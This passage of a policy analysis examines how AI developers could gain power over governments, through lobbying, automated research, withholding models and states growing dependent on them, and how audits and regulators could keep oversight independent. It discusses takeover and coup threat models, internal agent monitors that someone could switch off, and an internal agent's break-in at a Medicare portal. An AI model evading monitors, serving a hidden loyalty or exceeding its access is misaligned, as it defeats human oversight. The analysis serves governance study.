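So far, companies' desire for weak rules explains more of the record. Industry groups asked for a veto in Connecticut and for looser EU rules, and xAI sued over Colorado's law. No law in the table above clearly shuts out smaller developers. But a company can seek both kinds of advantage in one bill. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have imposed federal duties on the largest developers and barred new state duties in the same areas. A leading developer that already met the federal duties would have gained protection from stricter state laws while appearing to support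 regulation.

An assessor can tell these motives apart by comparing a company's public call for rules with what its lobbyists ask for on a particular bill. Wei and colleagues say that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. The most informative requests are for rules that would burden the company more than its rivals, such as a duty that applies only to the largest developers and that the company does not yet meet. If OpenAI or Anthropic lobbied for such a duty and also opposed overriding stricter state laws, neither account of capture would explain its lobbying well.

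## Estimating how far company power could grow with more capable AI

So far, companies have influenced AI policy without controlling it. That record may be a poor guide to the future, because today's developers still need large staffs, paying customers and the cooperation of governments. If AI allowed a developer to do without these, the developer could gain far more power than any company can now get through lobbying.

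The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. A developer automates its own research and so improves its models faster than before.
2. It keeps the best models for internal deployment instead of selling them.
3. It needs fewer workers, so its staff can no longer slow it down or expose it.
4. Officials can't see what its models do, and have nothing comparable.
5. Taxes, courts, licences and the state's other levers lose their force.

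*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, covers most of this argument. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what a few people could do if nobody else had AI as capable as theirs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for the fifth premise without relying on the first two. It argues that ordinary, steady adoption of AI could weaken people's control over the state even if no company ever had a secret lead. An assessor who rejects the idea of runaway research therefore still has to address the fifth premise.

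### Automating the research

AI systems already write code for the people who build their successors. If new models keep taking on more of this work, each advance could speed up the next.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the effect with an estimate that AI algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year a model of the same quality needs a third of the computing to train. They then suppose that automation raises the improvement to ninefold. The time t, in years, that it takes to make what used to be a year's progress follows from

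9^t = 3, so t = 0.5

A year's progress would take six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but because the gains compound, it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would require a 27-fold improvement each year. Either way, the example assumes the acceleration, so it can't serve as a forecast.

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area measured. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic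 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

A large share of the work does not translate directly into speed. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of research time that went to the work AI accelerates, before AI accelerated it, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.3 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, research would go about 5.3 times as fast. The work that AI doesn't accelerate therefore limits overall speed the most, and the last steps of automation would speed up research much more than the first.

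Anthropic has run into this limit. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the company's new bottleneck. Experiments also have to wait for computing power, however quickly an AI thinks of them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

Some economic models predict that automation would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), though METR adds that significant disagreement remains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI capable of designing its own successor has not been achieved and is not inevitable. The automation in the first premise is clearly under way, but nobody has yet shown the large acceleration that the rest of the argument needs.

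### Keeping the best models inside

Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a developer might stop selling its best model. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their work may earn the company more if used internally than if sold. Selling the model would also give rivals the same help.

Their evidence that companies already do this is thin, as they acknowledge. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These delays are years old, and at least one had a different motive, since OpenAI delayed Voice Engine to do safety research.

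Delaying a model's release can make a developer's lead longer than outsiders can measure. If the developer uses a model for six months before release, and rivals learn nothing about it until then and need four more months to match it, the real lead is ten months. If automation doubles the speed of the developer's research, it can make 20 months of progress at the old pace in that time. The advantage is smaller if rivals have also automated their research or have equally good models that they have not released.

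The need for revenue is the main obstacle to withholding a model for long. Anthropic, for example, needs income from customers to meet its spending commitments, and many customers would leave for a competitor if it sold only last year's models. A developer could keep withholding its best model only if investors covered all its spending, or if the gains from using the model internally came quickly enough to replace the lost sales. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make superintelligence its only product, as a company that may keep all its earlier systems to itself.

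Developers have so far compromised by selling their strongest cyber capabilities only to approved customers. This limits access to those capabilities but doesn't give the developers sole use of them.

### Needing fewer people

Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society, and that AI could replace all three. Stix and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companies. A union has little leverage over a firm that runs on AI, and developers could train AI systems not to strike.

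The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic's current figures show only that output per person has risen. Fortune (2026) reports that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The company could respond by hiring more people, fewer, or the same number.

Staff at the leading developers also still have influence, because a developer that depends on them can't easily ignore them. For example, protests by OpenAI employees preceded the cancellation of Greg Brockman's second political donation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, have asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

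Staff may see little of the work that AI agents do. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

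We cannot tell from the figures how many bad decisions the monitors missed. Anthropic also designed the monitoring to catch misbehaving agents, whereas the argument about power concerns people who give agents improper orders. An assessor should ask who can change or switch off the monitor, and whether anyone outside senior management would find out.

### What officials can see and match

Analysts often track AI progress through data centres and chip purchases. Stix and colleagues argue that these signals would not reveal an acceleration that came from a company running better software on chips it already had. Outsiders would notice only when the company released a model or something went wrong.

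*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports much of this. It finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and that it may be hard to detect an extreme acceleration or rule one out in advance. Anthropic's September figures are one such release, and the company could stop publishing them.

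The voluntary American testing scheme does not close the gap, because the government may get a model months after the developer's own staff began using it. The Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent, also became known only because OpenAI reported it. The fourth premise therefore has more support today than the others. But officials who can't see inside a company also have no evidence that it is hiding anything remarkable.

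Governments can try to keep up by using the same models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a June 2026 report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Such an arrangement gives the agency some of the company's skill, but the company can recall the engineers.

### Taxes, courts and the state's other levers

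Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write, interpret and enforce the law. A government that ruins its workforce loses revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. These pressures exist even in countries without fair elections. They would weaken if AI did most of the work, generated most of the taxable income and ran much of the police and the courts.

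States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, so citizens have less power over them, and rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

A state that needs its citizens less may depend more on AI companies, which would give those companies more power over it. If AI companies supply 2 per cent of a government's revenue and one threatens to move abroad over a new safety rule, officials can let it leave. If they supply 40 per cent, the same threat may stop the rule. AI companies would then have the kind of structural power that Tesla had in Brandenburg, but over a national budget. A company could also spend some of its growing profits on shaping the next rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic and political power to reinforce each other in this way.

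Taxing AI profits and distributing the revenue would protect people's incomes but not necessarily their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

The evidence that this has begun is weak. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American national income had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. *Gradual Disempowerment* also does not mainly predict that companies will win, since executives who must hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors could lose control too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a third of their work, citizens would keep much of their leverage.

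A large company can bargain with a state even without advanced AI. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). The sides eventually reached an agreement, so the companies could put pressure on the government but could not overrule it. More capable AI would strengthen such a threat if a hospital or a tax office depended on it.

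### The far end of the range

Forethought considers the extreme case, in which a very small group uses AI to seize a government illegally. Historically, a coup has needed many people to cooperate, and they could stop it by refusing. Forethought is concerned that replacing these people with AI systems loyal, perhaps secretly, to one leader could remove this check, especially if only that small group had access to the most capable systems.

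The people likely to carry out Forethought's scenario include heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies. The scenario requires AI much more advanced than anything that existed in April 2025, when Forethought wrote. Part of it also requires armies and governments to have given AI jobs that people now do. Forethought thinks the danger would be significantly greater if a single AI project led than if several competed closely.

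Stix and colleagues describe a slower route to power that doesn't require a plot. A government starts to rely on one company's AI for critical strategic work, and whoever controls the system comes to make the real decisions. This is lock-in on a larger scale, and an assessor can check for it with the same tests of dependence used for a benefits office.

### What 272 experts estimated

Expert surveys are another way to judge how seriously to take these concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed the three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

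For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. The results for "power centralization" were as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity without new safeguards | 3.47 out of 5 |
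| Chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards | 18% (95% interval 12.1–24.8%) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with practical safeguards | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% |

Power centralization came second among the experts' greatest concerns, after weapons and cyberattacks, and fourth out of 24 risks for severity. The severity ranking means little, because the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. The risks differ more in how much safeguards reduce them. Safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two-fifths. One expert said this was because the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

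The 18 per cent covers more than the chance that companies will take over a government. The study defined power centralization to include any group that gains power or resources through AI, so a surveillance state or a sharp rise in inequality would qualify. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert could therefore have been thinking of an economic loss.

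The estimates may also be too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do so. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Experts also disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The study is good evidence that many informed people consider the risk serious, but assessors should not treat the 18 per cent as a measured frequency in their calculations.

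### Why company power might not grow

A developer's models run on chips in data centers that need land, permits and a lot of electricity. The state controls these, along with the courts and the police, and an AI's skill at writing code cannot stop an official from disconnecting the power. The US government has already acted against one leading developer, Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Pentagon also banned Claude that year.

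This is the best objection to the fifth premise, at least for now. But officials have to know when to use a lever, and they may not if the company keeps its important models internal. They also have to be willing to accept the disruption, and disconnecting a data centre gets harder once a country's hospitals run on it. Smaller governments are even weaker. Developers forced Saline township to accept a data centre by suing it.

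Competition limits how much power any single company can gain. Stanford HAI (2026) found that 22 points separated the first and fourth developers in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first developer's model to the fourth's about 53 times in 100. Open-weight models follow the leading models within months. But these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use, and several equally matched companies could still push together for weaker rules.

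Public opposition also limits company power, since politicians who want to be re-elected have reason to heed voters' distrust of AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that protest works because the state needs the protesters. Public pressure could therefore weaken if states stop needing them, but every democracy still does.

The state might instead gain this power, by merging with AI companies' projects or taking partial control of them. Stix and colleagues mention both possibilities and think most of their concerns would remain in either case. Nationalisation would count as evidence against growth in company power, but it would not reassure anyone who worries that too few people control the technology. Regardless of who owns a model, assessors should therefore record who can give it orders and who can refuse them.

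### Observations that would change the estimate

The full argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If an assessor gives each premise a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, multiplying those chances gives about an 8 per cent chance that all five are true. At 80 per cent each, the result is 33 per cent. No evidence justifies numbers this exact, but estimating them shows which premise an assessor's conclusion depends on.

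A company can also gain power without every step in the chain. If the government can see little of what the company does and an agency depends on it, that could be enough to weaken one rule, even if research never accelerates. On present evidence, this moderate growth in power is much more likely than a company escaping the state's control.

| Premise | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
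|---|---|---|
| Automated research | progress stays at twice its earlier speed for a year, without an unusual rise in computing | AI leads most research but progress keeps its earlier pace |
| Best models kept inside | the time between internal use and release grows to a year or more | developers release new models within weeks of first using them |
| Fewer workers | output rises while staff numbers fall and people check less of the work | people remain the bottleneck and can still stop a project |
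| Officials can't see or match it | developers stop publishing figures, and officials learn of capabilities from accidents | officials test internal models and find errors in companies' accounts |
| Weaker state levers | a government drops a lawful order because it can't do without the company | courts and agencies enforce orders against the strongest developer |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for several of these rows. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. A sharp rise at one developer would suggest that AI was replacing researchers, though a jump in chip prices could also cause it. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. According to Mint, Anthropic has published a figure showing that about 6 per cent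 of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. A single week can't show a trend, so an assessor would need measurements made in the same way several times a year and from more than one developer.

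## Choosing measures that keep oversight independent

A measure helps only if it addresses the part of oversight that has failed. For example, more testers won't make a benefits office less dependent on its only supplier, and adding a second supplier won't reveal who paid for 20,000 emails to an air-quality board.

| Link in the chain | Measure | Who acts | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
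| An AI advantage brings rent | competition law, public computing | competition authorities, legislatures | litigation, computing budgets | the case outlasts the lead |
| Money buys influence | disclosure, waiting periods | legislatures, agencies | staff time, fewer recruits from industry | money moves to channels that nobody has to disclose |
| Government becomes dependent | better public pay, several suppliers with exit terms | legislatures, purchasing officials | salaries, standby contracts | both suppliers rent the same model |
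| Oversight weakens | right to inspect, independent audits | legislatures, regulators | inspectors, audit fees | the auditor wants to keep the client |
| Weak rules protect the lead | expiry dates on exemptions | legislatures | repeated political fights | renewal becomes routine |

### Expert staff and a right to inspect

The UK institute's hiring shows that governments can recruit without matching company salaries. But higher pay without a bigger budget means a smaller team. If a raise added $100,000 to the yearly cost of each employee, the US centre's $10 million would pay for about 22 people instead of 28.

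Skilled staff also need access to documents and models. The EU can already demand the documents and evaluate the models itself. Illinois has started with a weaker power. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The Act gives state officials no right to test the models.

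The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. Examples include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which hurt nobody, would probably not qualify.

A stronger law would let officials ask when staff first used a model, read the monitoring records, and test the model on the developer's premises. On-site testing is slower than testing on a government server, but it reduces the risk that someone steals the model. The law would still achieve little unless the regulator employed people who knew what to look for.

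### Suppliers and exit terms

Purchasing officials can best limit lock-in before they sign a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. They can ask for a long notice period, a cap on the price after a trial, and the right to take prompts, records and test cases to a competitor. In the benefits agency example, six months' notice cut the possible backlog by more than half.

Approving a second supplier reduced the backlog even more. Suppose the standby contract costs $2 million a year, a fifth as much as the main one. In a normal year the agency sees no benefit from it, so a budget office will be tempted to cut it. The agency can get more from the contract by sending a small share of real claims through the second system every month, which also tests whether the system works.

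### Disclosure and waiting periods

Congress could require lobbying reports to show how much a company spent on each bill and which side it took. This would close the largest gap in the current filings at little cost, though companies could still move money to nonprofit groups that keep their donors secret.

Agencies would learn more about mass messages to officials by requiring organisers to state who paid for the campaign and whether each named sender approved the text than by requiring an "AI-generated" label. The label would not help much, because honest residents also use AI to write letters and it might soon appear on nearly everything. Agencies would also have to contact a sample of the supposed senders to check the organisers' statements. If one person in five answers, an agency needs to contact 2,000 people to get the 400 replies that a reliable estimate requires.

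Waiting periods can limit the revolving door between government and industry. US law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but they can still take a job with a company the agency oversees. Banning such jobs for a period would go further, but it would discourage specialists who expect to return to industry from joining the government. The government could pay departing staff while they wait. If four testers a year left for developers and each received six months of a $195,000 salary, this would cost $390,000, slightly more than the full cost of one technical employee.

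### Competition law and public computing

A competition authority could challenge an exclusive contract that stops other firms from renting a model, but such cases are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. Leading AI models usually keep their lead for only weeks, so competition law is better suited to advantages that last for years, such as those gained through mergers and long-term deals for computing capacity.

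Public computing gives researchers an alternative to company money. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* reports that California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, laid the groundwork for a state-run cloud called CalCompute. A bill for a similar service in Illinois has stalled. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), the state senate sent it back to the Assignments committee in May.

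A state cloud is unlikely to create a rival to the leading developers. An annual budget of $100 million would be less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day. But a professor could use a state cloud to study open-weight models without asking a developer for help.

### Who picks the auditor and who reads the report

In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether a company does what it claims. An assessor can judge any audit law by asking who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and who gets the report.

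Illinois is the first US state to require such audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California's AB 1405 regulates auditors instead (the text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for a national law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal at length.

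| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | yes, yearly from 2028 | no, but auditors must register from 2029 | yes, within six months of the law |
| Who selects the auditor? | the developer | the client | the developer, possibly from licensed evaluators |
| Who pays? | the developer, whatever the result | the client | government or a pooled fund |
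| What may the auditor see? | all materials reasonably necessary | no right of access, but the report must list gaps | the unredacted risk report and the most capable models |
| Who gets the findings? | the public and the state, with redactions | the client | the public, from the evaluator directly |

In Illinois, an AI developer can't make its auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

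The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The Act does not expressly let the auditor run tests on the model. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, and the Act's central requirement is that the developer follow a safety framework it wrote itself, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

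The state gets only a redacted copy of the report. Developers make the first decision about what must be removed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Yet the Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" state officials from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to hold some. The attorney general might obtain one by suing, but would first need reason to suspect a violation, which the redactions may hide.

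The penalties are small for the largest companies. A developer that skips its audit faces up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry developers more. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns clients that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in court. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential.

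Several California bills originally included audits but lost them before becoming law. One was SB 53, an early version of which would have sent the audit results to the attorney general. Trade groups had argued that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" as a profession and has no agreed standards. Their concern was reasonable, because an audit by someone without standards or training might only provide false comfort.

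AB 1405 creates a registry and rules for auditors, who may not review their own work or have ties to a client that would impair their judgement. The legislature weakened one of these rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the client days later. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

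A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent assessments. The version that the committee analysed in July proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for auditors, with two seats for businesses that develop or deploy AI. Members from these businesses know what is practical, but they could also press for easy standards. Birhane and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker at each stage until its human-rights protections became optional.

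MLex (2026) describes the two California laws as a first step towards audit requirements. If a later law requires audits, the state will already have registered auditors. Until then, developers can choose whether to buy an audit.

Under the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, a federal centre would license the auditors, read their reports and refer violations for enforcement. Developers would still choose among licensed auditors, but an auditor that was too lenient with a client could lose its licence. This arrangement is better than Illinois's, provided the centre has enough staff to read the reports.

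### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Evaluators inside a company could see things that a yearly audit misses, such as a model that staff have used for months or a monitor that someone has switched off. But they might also start to think like the company's staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, and it limits how many years they can spend at one site for this reason. These inspectors work for the government, and a plant can't remove them.

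A pledge gives no such protection. Like the White House accord, it cannot be enforced in court, and a company could end the arrangement after an embarrassing finding. An assessor should ask for the contract and check who can dismiss the evaluator, whether the company can block publication, and whether the evaluator may go directly to a regulator. Anthropic's June proposal is a useful standard because it would leave evaluators largely free to publish their concerns, including any about the company's conduct during the review. If the company's contract allowed less, that would be worth reporting.

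OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Their support is some evidence that they want independent scrutiny, but the bill let them choose their auditors and redact the reports. Demanding auditors they could not choose would be stronger evidence.

### What changed after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, so a strict audit would have put both sources of income at risk.

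Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate after five years, and made members of the audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job with the client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and gets its money from compulsory fees.

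Companies still pay their auditors, and the problem persists. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the failure rate across all audits. But these failures are known only because a public body could open the auditors' files.

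Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees who had joined KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI regulators that keep test questions secret face the same risk when a tester leaves to work for a developer.

Illinois has adopted some of these reforms but has no body to inspect the auditors, and managers can still choose them. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that who chooses the auditors matters a great deal. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors by lottery to a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). A central fund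 paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's risk. But an AI regulator could adopt all the changes cheaply, since it would have only a few dozen audits a year to assign.

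### What drug fees bought

American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. Before then, the agency was short of reviewers, and companies lost sales while they waited for decisions. With the fees, the FDA hired more reviewers and decided faster. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and fees fund most of the agency's review of human drugs.

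A company pays the FDA's review fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so no single applicant can buy approval. But the industry has indirect influence, because the law authorising the fees expires every five years and the FDA negotiates new review deadlines with the industry before Congress renews it. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, deadlines that the industry helped to negotiate made some reviews worse.

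Illinois already uses this model for its own agency, requiring each large developer to pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. The state could extend the model to auditors by collecting the auditors' fees from all developers and assigning the auditors itself. But there are far fewer AI developers than drug companies. If eight developers share the bill equally and one stops operating in the state, the agency loses an eighth of that income until it can collect more from the rest. A legislature could protect the agency with a reserve fund and a fee that doesn't expire.

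### A regulator with $10 million

Suppose a regulator has $10 million a year and 30 major models to review. An employee costs $350,000 a year and can complete one review in that time while also developing tests. A contractor charges $500,000 per review. Computing adds $50,000 to each review, whoever does it, and one employee can supervise six contracted reviews.

| | Own team | Contractors | Mix |
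|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 25 | 3 | 16 |
| Models that employees review | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Models that contractors review | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Models that nobody reviews | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Total cost | $10 million | $9.85 million | $9.65 million |
| Models covered if the regulator can fill only 16 posts | 16 | 16 | 21 |

If the regulator can hire everyone it wants, its own team is the best choice. The team covers the most models, and the regulator has to rely on developers' accounts for only five. But public-sector pay makes hiring hard. If the regulator fills only 16 posts, using its own team covers 16 models and leaves $3.6 million unspent, while the mix covers 21.

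Relying only on contractors is the worst option here. The regulator relies on developers to test 14 models and on contractors to test the rest, and its three employees could not repeat a test if they doubted the result. Many contractors also want work from developers.

If the regulator uses both employees and contractors, the employees can check the contractors' work. If two of the six contracted reports are too favourable and employees repeat two of the six reviews at random, they have a 60 per cent chance of catching at least one bad report. Repeating the reviews reduces the number of models covered from 21 to 19. The checks may still be worthwhile, because contractors have a reason to be careful when they know that someone might repeat their work.

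A pooled fee could fund reviews of the nine remaining models. The contracted reviews and two more supervisors would cost $5.65 million, or $565,000 each if ten developers split it equally. That is just over 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold.

These results depend on the assumed prices. If a contractor charged $250,000 per review, contractors alone could cover 27 models, two more than the regulator's own team. The regulator would then have to decide how much extra dependence to accept in exchange for wider coverage.

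### Rules that also bind the government

The strongest objection to these measures is that a more capable state could misuse its powers. It might punish a critic, go easy on a friendly company, or hide an embarrassing test result. Events in 2026 support this concern. A California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, and officials reportedly ordered the US testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations.

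Better pay and inspection rights make the state stronger without limiting how it uses that strength. Legislatures should therefore pair them with rules for officials:

- **Criteria set in advance.** The regulator applies one published threshold to every developer. An official who wants to exempt an ally has to do so openly.
- **Separate decision-makers.** The official who negotiates a company's contract does not assess its risk. In Anthropic's case, Emil Michael did both.
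- **A duty to publish.** Test results come out after a fixed period unless a named official explains in writing why they can't.
- **Court review.** Illinois's attorney general has to win a civil case before a developer pays a penalty for skipping an audit. This slows enforcement but makes it harder to use as a threat.
- **Limits on the use of secrets.** Officials may not pass what they learn in an inspection to a rival or use it in a contract dispute.

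Some measures against company influence also limit officials. Assigning auditors by lottery stops a minister from sending the harshest one to a company he dislikes. A disclosure law can cover officials' contacts with legislators, so the public sees a letter like the one the White House sent to Utah's senate. Waiting periods restrict officials directly. Exit terms protect suppliers less, because US government contracts usually let the government end them whenever it wants.

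Appointments are harder to get right. SB 813's author agreed to let legislative leaders fill two of the seats on California's commission after an advocacy group warned that the governor would otherwise have too much influence. Splitting the appointments helps only while different people hold the appointing offices, and it can deadlock a commission. Even a body with its own income can lose its leader for political reasons. The chair of the accounting oversight board left in July 2025 after the new head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, asked her to resign.

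Outsiders can check for favouritism if the regulator publishes how many of each developer's models it tested, how long the testing took and what penalties it sought. With only a few developers, a difference in treatment might be due to chance or to how the developers behaved. But if a company whose executives fund the governing party goes two years without an inspection while its rivals have several, the regulator should have to explain why.
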